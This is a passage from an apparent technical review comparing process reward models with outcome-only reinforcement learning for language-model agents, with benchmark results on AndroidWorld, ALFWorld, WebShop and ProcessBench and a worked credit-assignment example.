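|---|---:|---:|
| Original agent | 32.8% | 38 |
| PRM chooses among candidate actions | 37.9% | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | 37.0% | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning with step rewards | 40.5% | 47 |

The gain over the original agent is 7.7 points, or nine tasks, but the lead over outcome rewards is only four tasks. The trainer also started the critic from the PRM's weights, which may have helped.

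Human annotators judged all 52,000 training actions as right or wrong, so this result isn't evidence for labels computed from outcomes. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations, because its judgements were clearly less reliable. Half of the actions came from AndroidWorld's environment, so the PRM was trained on the kind of screens it would have to judge. The reward formula rewards correct steps and correct formatting, but not finishing the task. The guarantees of shaping theory don't cover such a reward, so its success probably depends on accurate labels and on stopping training before the agent learns to exploit their errors.

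The decision model produced larger gains. Over full training runs, it raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones, and on WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%. The model is given the run's outcome when it scores the steps, so its labels combine that outcome with a judgement about each action. Fan, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is not potential-based and can change the policy that training converges to. Dense rewards can also lower performance without any obvious exploit. Robometer, for example, did worse than the plain success signal on two LIBERO suites.

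### The case for outcome-only training

Training only on outcomes avoids most of these problems. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's team listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts while developing its R1 reasoning model.

Outcome-only training also makes some distinctions between steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that, when several responses to one prompt begin with the same text, GRPO's updates equal those from a step reward for that shared beginning. The step reward is the average outcome of the responses that share it, which amounts to a small rollout label. (The proof assumes one update per batch and a common version of the loss.)

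In the three address-change runs, for example, the average outcome is 2/3, so each step in a successful run gets +1/3 and each step in the failed run gets −2/3. All three runs open the orders page first, and the credits for that step cancel. The direct run and the failed run then open the right order, which gets a total of −1/3, while opening the wrong order, as the other successful run does, gets +1/3. Three runs are too few to rank these two steps correctly, but a larger group would usually favour opening the right order.

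The same calculation shows that a shared step counts once for every run that contains it, so common steps can dominate the update. Correcting this flaw roughly doubled training speed in the paper's experiments on mathematical reasoning.

The theorem of Jia and colleagues that outcome data suffice offers limited reassurance for language-model agents. In their proof, errors in the fitted step rewards can't go undetected by cancelling each other, because many runs reach the same state from different beginnings and then continue in different ways. If the state is the whole text so far, each state has only one possible beginning. They point out that good coverage of states then essentially requires good coverage of whole runs, which can take exponentially more data.

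Outcomes also can't be used to compare attempts when all of them fail. In the first round of the decision-model experiments, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 task groups in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop. Setlur and colleagues also found that, with 64 or more attempts per problem, their 2-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems after outcome-only training than before it, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar.

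Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use outcomes to train the judge instead of the agent. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a finished run, reasons about it, labels every step and predicts whether the run succeeded. It gets a reward only if that last prediction is right. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. A PRM trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it used an older base model.

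Their analysis explains when this should work. Let $Z$ be the model's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $O$ the outcome, $X$ what the model has extracted from the run before reasoning, and $p$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) \;\ge\; H(O \mid X) - H_b(p) - H(O \mid Y, X).$$

The left side is the amount of information the reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, $H$ measures uncertainty and $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The reasoning must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the model predicts it well, and the step labels nearly determine it.

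In mathematics, the step labels usually determine the outcome, but for agents they are a poorer guide to it. On AgentProcessBench, the same model's accuracy at finding the first harmful step rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.
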